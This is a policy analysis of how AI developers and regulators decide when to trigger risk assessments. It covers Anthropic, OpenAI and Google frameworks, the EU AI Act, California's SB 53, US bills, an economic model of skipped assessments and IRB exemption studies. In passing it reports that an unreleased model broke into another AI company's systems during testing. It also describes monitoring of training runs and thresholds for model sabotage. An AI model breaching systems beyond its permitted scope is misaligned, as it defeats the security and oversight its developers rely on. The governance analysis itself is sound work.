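Anthropic began with fixed triggers. Its first policy required it to test a model again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or three months had passed. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better methods, so training a model twice as efficiently on the same machines doubles it. The policy also called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that the tests should set off a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that fell just short of setting off the warning could grow at most fourfold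 before the next round of tests, so it would still be at least a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

That calculation assumes that testers know where the dangerous level is and how quickly abilities grow with computing power. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that testers didn't know this well enough, and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts. It kept the fourfold trigger but changed the three-month trigger to six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Google applies the same reasoning as the old buffer to its "alert thresholds", which it sets so that a model should reach the alert before it can reach a critical level between two assessments. But Google doesn't publish a growth factor or maximum interval that would let outsiders check the margin.

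Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, a complete rewrite from February 2026, replaced the compute trigger with the scheduled Risk Reports. Each report covers every model that was publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes internal models the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

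Anthropic must publish an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model. The second is when it determines that a model used only inside the company could pose risks of sabotage or automated research significantly beyond those of every model it has already analysed publicly. In the second case, it must publish within 30 days of the determination, so it could take two months to reach that determination and still meet the deadline.

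The change also moved the trigger later. The old rule required testing as a model grew, whether or not anyone was using it yet, while the new ones require a publication, mostly once a model is in use. Anthropic still tests its models before release, but its policy no longer limits how much a model may grow between tests.

### The "cannot rule out" rule

A test of a dangerous ability usually measures something easier than the ability. If a model can't exploit a flaw in a simplified program, it almost certainly can't break into a bank, but a model that can exploit the flaw might still fail at the bank. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document explaining how the company meets its legal duties, says that some of the company's evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has.

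Capable models therefore tend to be ones that the easy tests no longer show to be safe but that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, a developer treats such a model as if it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI says it has done this "out of an abundance of caution" even without direct evidence that a model had crossed a threshold. In August 2026, it applied the rule to an upcoming model named Astra. It concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity when it had only a few days of test results and some expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had crossed the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, the stricter security it ordered in August would have come 25 days later.

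The rule makes sense when a missed trigger does far more harm than a needless one. Suppose clearing a dangerous model would do 50 times as much damage as restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model is then the better choice whenever the chance that it is dangerous is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A company that waited until it was 90% sure the model was dangerous would be treating a needless restriction as nine times worse than a missed danger.

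None of the companies gives a figure like this, so "cannot rule out" is an open standard. OpenAI also says it has applied this standard but doesn't promise to do so every time. Anthropic went further in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. In Anthropic's current policy, the burden of proof varies by threshold. The sabotage threshold applies once it is "plausible" that a model in a sensitive position could carry out sabotage, so doubt is enough to trigger it. The automated research threshold applies only if Anthropic determines that its conditions hold.

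The rule also becomes less informative as models improve. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on one public test of turning known flaws into attacks, and a perfect score can't show the limits of a model's abilities. Unless testers keep inventing harder tests, they will eventually be unable to rule out danger from any new model. Treating all new models as dangerous might be right, but the rule would then no longer distinguish between them.

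Google handles doubt through its alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and writes a response plan. If Google finds that the risks are acceptable and the critical level is still far off, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. A threshold that triggers too early does need updating, but the company making that decision is also the one that finds the threshold inconvenient.

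### Who decides and who can overrule

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. It considers the scores but isn't bound by them, because the framework calls for "holistic judgment".

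The group only advises, however. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company's leadership makes the final decision and can approve or reject the group's recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's advice, so a rejected warning would probably not stay secret inside the company. Outsiders evaluate a model's dangerous abilities only if OpenAI thinks deeper testing is warranted, and only when it is "available and feasible".

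The group also depends on the people who prepare its evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). In November the company announced that four outside organisations would work inside it as "embedded assessors". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as evaluating the alignment of the company's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. Their work should improve the evidence, but the Preparedness Framework does not give outside assessors a vote on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

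At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on most reports, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But both the board and the trust must approve a report if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already impose similar risks. This is sensible, because every company in a race can make that argument, and it grows stronger as the others become more careless.

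Anthropic must get an outside review of a report when the report covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded crosses the threshold for automated research, and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that the second condition holds. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold probably satisfies the first condition, at least for its newest models. The company asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, which can embarrass it, but reviewers have no power to stop it.

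Google's framework lets "the appropriate governance function" accept the risk of a limited release without a full assessment. It allows for outside experts and governments to take part "where appropriate", which again leaves Google to decide whether to invite them.

### What follows, and OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI had not specified these when it wrote the framework in 2025, but said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical.

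Astra reached it first. OpenAI tightened security and paused work on the model that didn't yet meet the new requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) traced the decision to Astra and to a separate incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into another AI company's systems during testing.

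The August announcement also added some new triggers. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which a model uses tools, provided the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship. For Astra, the requirement covers any use of tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This follows the same "cannot rule out" rule but adds a deadline. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses.

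OpenAI has been slower to rewrite the Preparedness Framework itself. It released Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) still classified the model under the existing framework. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that the company was working on a framework to codify this. Such a rule would move the main trigger from release to training, where a dangerous ability first appears. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and release. But no third version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December. The thresholds of April 2025 therefore still apply, and the stricter practices OpenAI has since added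 are in its announcements.

The consequences at Google depend on how it plans to use the model. Google treats a model that reaches none of the levels as an acceptable risk without further argument, so this judgment depends heavily on the original measurement. If a model reaches a level for misuse, Google must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing it to outsiders, but not before using it internally or developing it further. For AI research and misalignment, the requirement also covers high-risk internal uses. Google may also take into account what other companies' models can already do. OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment, but only if it acknowledges the adjustment publicly and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

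Anthropic has loosened the link between thresholds and consequences the most. Earlier versions of its policy committed it not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In the current version, Anthropic sets out what the whole industry should do at each threshold but says it cannot commit to taking those steps alone, because careless competitors would then set the pace of development. It still promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Otherwise, when a model crosses a threshold, the company mainly has to explain publicly why it is going ahead.

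### The EU's AI Act

The first trigger in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the amount of computation used to train a model. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would reach that threshold in about 29 days. Developers have to book the machines in advance, so they can usually work out before training begins whether they will exceed it.

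The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. In the notification, it may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission makes the final decision, and if it rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification.

The Act also lets the Commission designate models below the threshold on its own initiative, using criteria that include a model's size, training data, benchmark performance and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

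A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons, but the Commission doesn't have to designate the model. A neighbour can refer a quarry in Western Australia in a similar way, but only the panel can send a qualified alert. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

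Once a model has this classification, its provider must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. A signatory writes a safety framework, gives it to the Commission's AI Office and carries out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It also runs lighter evaluations along the way at "trigger points", which can be dates, amounts of computing power, stages of development or changes in who has access. The regulator requires these trigger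 points, but the company chooses and justifies them.

After release, a signatory must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. Google uses almost the same words for deciding when a new version needs a full assessment, so the legal trigger and Google's own are becoming more alike. A signatory must also normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, even if it has seen no reason to.

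For AI systems built for particular purposes, the Act relies much more on self-triggering. An annex lists uses that are normally high-risk, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits. Under Article 6(3), a provider may nevertheless judge that its own system poses no significant risk, provided that the system does one of these things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
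- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing human assessments unless a person properly reviews them
- prepares for an assessment that comes within one of the listed uses

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A program that converts job applications into a standard format could probably qualify, while one that ranks the applicants by predicted performance could not. Many products fall between the two. A tool that summarises each application for a recruiter might only do preparatory work, or it might determine what the recruiter notices.

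A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its assessment before it sells the system and enter the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty. The amendments the EU agreed in 2026 kept it, so regulators can search the database for doubtful exemption claims. The amendments also postponed the main obligations for the listed uses to December 2027. National authorities can evaluate a system they believe a provider has misclassified, and can fine the provider if it did so to escape the rules.

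### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models whose training, including later modifications, took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other things, its thresholds for identifying models that could pose a catastrophic risk and how it assesses whether a model has reached them.

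The state doesn't choose or approve those thresholds. It requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A vague framework is safer for a company than a precise one, because a company that promises to test every three months can be in violation if it tests three days late. The law limits this advantage somewhat by naming the topics a framework has to cover and by requiring companies to publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days of a material change.

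The law also sets several triggers itself. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, although it explains in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

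Because the law enforces published frameworks, companies have an incentive to keep their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI's May 2026 document serves as both its California framework and its public summary for the European code. It counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage as severe, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. But the May document's approach to manipulation is still exploratory, with no tiers, and most of its tiers for loss of control are provisional. Anthropic also handles California's requirements in a separate compliance framework. A company that broke a promise found only in its voluntary policy might therefore not violate SB 53, unless it had also misled the public about the risk.

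### The bills in Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would give the federal government a larger role in these decisions. None had become law by early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

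Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the clearest trigger. A developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model, so a planned release would trigger the review. This requirement is closer to the rule for new drugs than to anything in SB 53. The Act would do less about models that a company uses only internally, where Anthropic and OpenAI now see some of the most serious risks.

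The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could notice a worrying model during training without waiting for a notification. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This would make capability growth a trigger, somewhat like Anthropic's abandoned fourfold rule, but the government would enforce it. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

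Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act includes evaluations and the power to block a model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to judge case by case what level of danger is unacceptable. All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer in California would still have to follow the framework it wrote.

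## Theory: when a developer gains by not starting an assessment

Many of these rules rely on developers to start assessments they would rather avoid. The economics of law enforcement can help predict when they will. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, reprinted from 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources elsewhere. In this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, and it also fits a company that skips a compulsory assessment.

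Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added the option to self-report. In their model, people who have caused harm can report it and pay a fixed sanction, or stay silent and risk a larger one. If they care only about the average outcome, they report when the fixed sanction is no larger than the larger sanction multiplied by the chance of detection. If staying silent carried a 5% chance of a €2 million fine, they would pay at most €100,000 to report.

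A developer has a similar choice, because the cost of an assessment is certain while the penalty for skipping it is not. But an assessment can also benefit the developer by preventing an accident the developer would have to pay for.

### The developer's calculation

A developer that wants to keep its expected costs as low as possible starts an assessment if

d × F + r × p × L > C

The penalty the developer expects for skipping the assessment is d × F, and the loss it expects the assessment to prevent is r × p × L. The numbers in this example are invented.

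| Symbol | Meaning | Example (money in thousands of euros) |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of the assessment, including delay | 500 |
| d | Chance that the authorities detect the omission | 5% |
| F | Penalty for the omission | 2,000 |
| p | Chance that the project causes harm | 2% |
| r | Share of that risk that the assessment removes | 70% |
| L | Developer's own loss if the harm occurs | 5,000 |

An assessment would spare the developer an expected penalty of 100 (5% of 2,000). It would also remove 70% of a 2% chance of losing 5,000, which is worth 70. The assessment is therefore worth 170 to the developer but costs 500, so the developer doesn't start one.

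Now suppose the harm to society, including the developer's own loss, would be 50,000. The assessment would prevent an expected 700 of harm at a cost of 500, so society would be better off by 200 if the developer did it. This sum excludes the fine, which only moves money from the developer to the state. To change the developer's decision, the chance of detection would have to reach 21.5%, more than four times its present level.

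By the same formula, with the other numbers unchanged, this developer starts an assessment only if the chance of harm is above about 11.4%, while society gains from one whenever the chance is above about 1.4%. If the law required an assessment whenever society gains from one, every project with a chance of harm between those two figures would be a missed trigger. Without any penalty, the developer's cut-off would be 14.3%, so a rarely imposed fine makes little difference.

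The gap exists mainly because the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm. According to Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, this can happen because victims may never sue or because the company may be unable to pay them in full.

Limited assets also make the cheapest remedy, a larger fine, less effective. In the formula, raising the fine from 2,000 to 8,600 has the same effect as raising the chance of detection to 21.5%. Raising the fine avoids the cost of more inspectors, so Becker's model favours rare detection and heavy punishment if offenders are indifferent to risk. But a developer that owns only 5,000 can't pay 8,600, and a fine of 5,000 would deter it only if the chance of detection reached 8.6%. *Homo Juridicus* (van Rooij, 2020) also calls the proof that sanctions deter people inconclusive, so the evidence for heavy sanctions is weaker than the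 formula suggests.

A developer may also prefer not to know how risky its project is. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2015) point out in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* that information about its risk helps a company reduce the cost of accidents, but can also lead insurers to class it as a worse risk. If there were a 20% chance that the findings would cost this developer another 500, the expected cost of the assessment would rise to 600, and the chance of detection would have to reach 26.5%.

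Few developers will write this calculation down, and Becker's approach doesn't require them to, since it doesn't assume that people have perfect knowledge or calculate quickly. At least in this simple form, though, it leaves out conscience. When van Stekelenburg, Dijkstra and van Steenbergen surveyed Dutch businesses about illegal cartels, personal norms were the strongest predictor of their attitudes. Some developers will therefore assess a project at a loss because they think it is right. The formula is better at predicting where omissions will be common than what any one company will do.

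### Omissions without bad faith

The calculation so far assumes that the developer knows the rule applies. If it sees an even chance that its project meets the condition, the expected penalty falls from 100 to 50, and the chance of detection would have to reach 43% to deter it. A vague threshold therefore weakens enforcement even against a developer that weighs the odds honestly.

People also tend to read vague rules in ways that suit them, and they may sincerely believe their own reading. Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, tested this with 1,620 American online workers. Each participant moved a circle past a traffic light to a finish line. They started with £1 and lost 5 pence every second until they finished. The rule was to wait for the green light, which came after 12 seconds, but participants knew nobody would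 punish them for ignoring it.

When the light went straight from red to green, 58% of participants waited for green. When it turned yellow after nine seconds, only 39% did. The share who moved on red stayed the same, so the whole drop came from people who moved on yellow, which saved them at most 15 pence. Compliance was also 39% among participants who saw someone else go after nine seconds, while the light was still red. Seeing someone obey the rule raised compliance only slightly, to 64%.

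The rule in this experiment was hardly ambiguous, since it depended on telling yellow from green. A phrase such as "likely to result in a high risk" is far more open to interpretation. But a company may have to defend its reading to a lawyer or a data protection officer, whereas the participants did not have to defend theirs to anyone.

The experiment can't show whether those who moved on yellow had misunderstood the rule or wanted an excuse. Puntiroli et al. (2025) found in *Seeing through the fog* that dishonesty rose with ambiguity and fell after brief training in how to resolve that ambiguity. This suggests that confusion accounts for part of the problem, and that worked examples might prevent some missed triggers without new penalties.

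Some developers don't know the rule exists. They expect no penalty, so a larger fine can't change their decision unless they hear about it. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Van Rooij's review of the evidence concludes that most people don't know legal rules, and that professional training doesn't guarantee this knowledge. According to Global Relay's *What behavioral science teaches us about compliance*, school administrators are unfamiliar with education law, and doctors are unaware of important parts of health law and of the rules on their own liability. In the Dutch survey, better knowledge of competition law was associated with stronger deterrence, but this may be because businesses that already take the law seriously learn more about it.

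### The case for letting developers decide

Lawmakers still have good reason to leave the threshold judgment to developers, who usually know more about their projects than any official. The hospital with the voice app knows whether its nurses will act on the depression score, but an authority knows only what the hospital puts in its application. Shavell includes such differences in knowledge among the factors that decide whether lawsuits after an accident work better than safety rules before it. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows that regulators who know too little about a risk won't reduce it by the right amount. Lawsuits alone also fall short, so it is generally best to use both.

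Developers can also decide early, while they are still designing a project and can easily move a road or leave out a dataset. An authority may first hear of the project when the plans are nearly final.

Self-triggering also spares regulators many trivial cases. If officials had to examine all 1,000 projects in the earlier screening example, 950 would be harmless. Even short reports can cost more than they save. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a report spares the authority a possible examination, but the authority has to process the report. If it would otherwise have examined 5% of cases, self-reporting saves money only if processing a report costs less than about a nineteenth as much as an examination. Processing costs are one reason the police don't ask drivers to report every improper left turn.

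These advantages depend on developers acting on what they know, and the formula shows why they may not. One compromise is to require a short notice from every developer and let the authority decide which projects need a full assessment. Suppose the notice costs 20 and the penalty for not sending it is the same as before, with the same 5% chance of detection. A developer would send the notice only if it thought the authority was less than about 19% likely to demand a full assessment. A developer that knew its project was dangerous would expect a higher chance and not send one, so the notices would come mainly from developers that believed their projects were safe.

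Kaplow and Shavell's solution is for the authority to examine non-reporters more often than people who report some harm. To do this, data protection authorities would have to look for controllers that have never done a DPIA, and the FDA for trials whose sponsors never filed an IND. Inspecting the files that developers send in is easier, but those files come from developers who have already decided to comply.

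### Four predictions

The theory predicts that developers will miss more triggers where the authorities are unlikely to detect an omission. They would therefore miss more under rules that let them decide in private, such as the exemption for drugs already on the market, than under rules that require a published decision. Banks provide some indirect evidence, because they must judge which customer transactions are suspicious enough to report. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections and found that inspections led banks to report more. If developers missed just as many triggers where inspections were frequent, ignorance would be a more likely explanation than weak enforcement.

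Where a numerical limit triggers the assessment, projects should cluster just below it. Officials can easily check whether a project is above the limit, so a developer that is above it and skips the assessment can expect to be caught. In the example, the assessment costs the developer 500 and is worth 70 to it, so staying below the limit would save it 430. The developer would shrink or split the project if doing so cost less than that.

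Money launderers already behave this way. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so launderers break large deposits into smaller ones to stay under the limit (Takáts 2006, *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*). The law counters this with an open standard. Institutions must also report transactions of $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect that a customer designed them to evade the reporting rules, according to *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements*, from the trade association America's Credit Unions.

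Developers can also be expected to resolve borderline cases in their own favour. If they were merely confused about the rules, they would err in both directions, and some would assess projects that didn't need it. Developers who read the rules to suit themselves would mostly miss required assessments, and would miss more of them where the wording is vaguer or the assessment more expensive. Testing this requires someone with no stake in the result to judge the same cases, because a count of assessments can't show whether developers skipped required ones or did unnecessary ones.

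Finally, people can be expected to report too much where the law punishes only omissions and a report costs little. Takáts applies this to American banks, which risk a fine if they fail to report money laundering but not if they report an innocent customer. If a report costs a bank $50 and an omission could lead to a fine of $25 million, reporting is worthwhile when the chance of the fine is above 1 in 500,000. When banks report nearly everything, investigators can no longer tell from a report which transactions the banks really suspect.

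The American figures fit this account. From 1997 to 2000, the number of suspicious activity reports from banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year. From 2001 to 2004, as fines rose, it grew by about 45,000 a year. Yet money laundering prosecutions had peaked in 1999. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) complained that institutions were coming to believe they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. Much else changed after the attacks of September 2001, so the figures don't prove that fines caused the decline in prosecutions. In Italy, Gara and colleagues found that the increase in reports after inspections was not limited to low-quality ones, so stricter enforcement doesn't necessarily produce large numbers of useless reports.

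Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. The problem has persisted in the United States, where FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance in October 2025 to help institutions reduce unnecessary filings, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). Developers are less likely to carry out too many full risk assessments, because an assessment costs far more than a report. If the expected penalty were 100, a developer might send a notice costing 20 even if it doubted that the rule applied, but skip an assessment costing 500 even if it knew that the rule applied.

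## Comparisons of self-assessment with independent judgment

Measuring how often developers misjudge a threshold requires two judgments of the same case, one from the developer and one from someone with no stake in the answer. Researchers seldom get both, because a developer that decides against an assessment rarely has to show anyone its records of the case. The most direct comparison comes from American universities, where investigators answered questions to determine whether their own studies were exempt from ordinary ethics review, and institutional review boards (IRBs) judged the same studies separately.

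### A questionnaire for exempt research

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a joint effort by ten US federal agencies and 154 research institutions, aims to reduce the paperwork that comes with research grants, according to Temple University's *IRB Wizard*. In 2014 it began piloting an online questionnaire, or "wizard", that asks investigators about their study and tells them whether it is exempt. The partnership took the questions from OHRP's flowcharts, so the wizard resembles the checklist that OHRP describes as a compromise between self-exemption and outside review.

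Ten volunteer universities contributed 542 studies to a pilot of an automated wizard for processing minimal-risk research, which ended in 2017. Each study went through the wizard, and the university's IRB reviewed it independently. Investigators needed less than 15 minutes on average to answer the wizard's questions and get a decision, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*.

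The wizard fully processed only 264 of the studies, and its answer matched the IRB's in 81% of those, or about 214. The wizard's developers, who also wrote this account of it, suggest that agreement might have been as high as 94%. They reach that figure (247 of 264) by counting 33 of the roughly 50 mismatches as matches. In at least 10 of the mismatches, the university had applied stricter criteria than the federal rules require, and in up to 23 more, the investigator had misunderstood the exempt categories.

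The first adjustment is reasonable, since an investigator who follows the federal rule hasn't made a mistake just because the university asks for more. The second is harder to accept, because misunderstanding the rule is one of the main ways self-triggering fails. A measure of how well investigators judge their own studies should include those 23 cases. With only the first adjustment, agreement is 224 of 264, or about 85%. The 94% is better read as an estimate of how the wizard would perform if everyone understood its questions.

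More than half of the studies never reached a decision at all.

| What happened to the study | Approximate number | Share of 542 |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard flagged vulnerable participants, a conflicting relationship or a similar concern | 158 | 29% |
| Wizard flagged answers that suggested confusion over basic definitions | 120 | 22% |
| Wizard reached a decision that matched the IRB's | 214 | 39% |
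| Wizard reached a decision that did not match | 50 | 9% |

The wizard's designers intended it to stop at difficult cases, such as research on prisoners or a lecturer's study of their own students, so the 81% comes from the easier half of the sample. The group of 120 is more worrying because these investigators appeared to have trouble with the official meanings of "research" and "human subjects", which determine whether the rules apply. A questionnaire can catch this confusion when the answers contradict each other, but an investigator working alone might conclude that the study wasn't research on human subjects and never open the questionnaire.

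The association does not break the 50 mismatches down into missed and needless triggers, so readers can infer very little about safety from the agreement rate. Suppose the IRBs found that 220 of the 264 studies were exempt and 44 needed review. The wizard would agree with the IRBs on 81% of the studies if it sent 50 exempt studies to review along with all 44 that needed it. It would have the same agreement rate if it wrongly exempted all 44 and sent 6 exempt studies to review.

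The wizard may have missed some triggers because it did not screen well enough for sensitive information, such as admissions of crime or drug abuse, in studies that could identify the people who made them. The partnership has since added questions on these subjects, and on mental illness, sexual behaviour, immigration status and personal finances. The revised wizard refers a study to the IRB if it collects such information together with names or other identifiers. It would refer the hospital's archive study of the depression app, because the recordings concern mental illness and a voice can identify a patient.

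The revised version also puts the disqualifying questions first, explains the two definitions more fully and covers fewer categories of research. In one demonstration, an investigator learned in less than four minutes that a project was ineligible. These changes probably reduce missed triggers but send more harmless studies to the IRB.

The pilot has another limit that better questions would not fix. An IRB was going to review every study anyway, so investigators had little to gain from answering in their own favour, and the pilot mostly measured honest misunderstanding. When a university actually relies on such a tool, a convenient answer saves the investigator time. Iowa State University, which uses a wizard to certify exemptions, warns in its *Exempt Review Wizard* guidance (2024) that the result is correct only if every response is accurate. It also bars research teams with a conflict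 of interest related to the study from using the wizard. The University of Tennessee Health Science Center leaves the decision to the chair or another senior member of the IRB instead of the investigator.

### When the reviewer is wrong

Giving the decision to the IRB helps only if the IRB gets it right. Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, checked 313 IRB-approved protocols (written study plans). They used OHRP's decision charts to find the level of review the rules required for each protocol, then compared it with the level the IRB had used.

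The IRBs' choice of review level agreed with the charts for 97.8% of the 140 protocols sent to the full board and 93.8% of the 113 given expedited review, in which one or more experienced members can approve a study without a meeting. For the 60 protocols labelled exempt, agreement was only 75%. Ten of these needed IRB review, six at the expedited level and four before the full board. The other five mismatches presumably didn't even need an exemption, for example because they weren't research on people.

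Across the three groups, the IRBs chose the right level of review for about 288 of the 313 protocols, or 92%. But one in six of the exempt studies should have been reviewed. That share is a rough estimate because the sample included only 60 exempt protocols, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 28%. The audit also could not count studies that investigators never submitted, since all 313 protocols had reached an IRB.

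The Federal Demonstration Partnership tested a wizard based on OHRP's charts against IRB decisions, which it treated as correct. Hall and colleagues did the reverse, testing IRB decisions against OHRP's charts. Some of the wizard's 50 apparent errors could therefore have been the IRBs' errors.

Suppose an IRB labels 60 studies exempt, but 10 of them need review. A tool that made no mistakes would disagree with the IRB about those 10, so its agreement rate would be 83%. A tool that repeated all of the IRB's mistakes would have an agreement rate of 100%. A higher agreement rate can therefore go with lower accuracy when the judge used for comparison is unreliable.

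IRBs also disagree among themselves about the level of review a study needs. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* reports how 14 hospitals handled one standardized protocol. All of them approved it without changes, but 12 used expedited review and two sent it to the full board. An investigator who judged that the study needed expedited review would therefore have agreed with 12 hospitals and disagreed with two. Two hospitals picked at random would have used the same level of review about 74% of the time. The 14 decisions were not entirely independent, because one hospital accepted another institution's approval instead of doing its own review.

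No authority has better answers against which to check all self-assessments. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the responsible agencies had not examined whether institutional review boards (IRBs) are effective. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, separates a board's administrative work from its decisions. It is easy to measure how many days a board takes to reply, but measuring whether it decided well requires agreement on what a good decision is. Charts from the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) solve part of this problem by showing which level of review the rules require, but they can't show whether those rules pick out the studies that are likely to hurt someone.

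### From surveys to severe risks

A wrongly exempted survey can harm someone, for example by exposing their drug use to an employer, but it is unlikely to kill anyone. A drug company or AI developer that missed triggers at the same rate could do far more damage, so a rate that a university might tolerate would be unacceptable for them.

The rate would probably differ too. The Common Rule lists the kinds of study it exempts, so a questionnaire can consist of fairly concrete questions about who takes part and what the investigator records. Such questions are harder to write for a "significant" increase in the risk of a cancer drug, or for an AI model's ability to help with a cyberattack. Investigators struggled even with definitions that OHRP had laid out in flowcharts, so developers are likely to struggle more with open-ended standards.

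Large developers can employ specialists who know the definitions, so the confusion that stopped 120 studies in the pilot would be less common among them than among university investigators. But they have much stronger reasons to reach a convenient answer. An exemption usually saves an investigator some forms and waiting, whereas a decision that a model or drug needs no further study can save a company months of delay. The pilot can't show how investigators would have behaved with that much at stake.

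The most relevant result for severe risks is probably that 4 of 60 exempt protocols (about 7%) in the audit by Hall and colleagues were full-board studies. Someone had placed research that the rules treat as most in need of scrutiny in the category that needs the least, under reviewers whose job was to tell the categories apart. The percentage may not hold in other fields, but the example shows that studies wrongly labeled low-risk can include those that need the most scrutiny as well as borderline cases.

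### Too many safety reports

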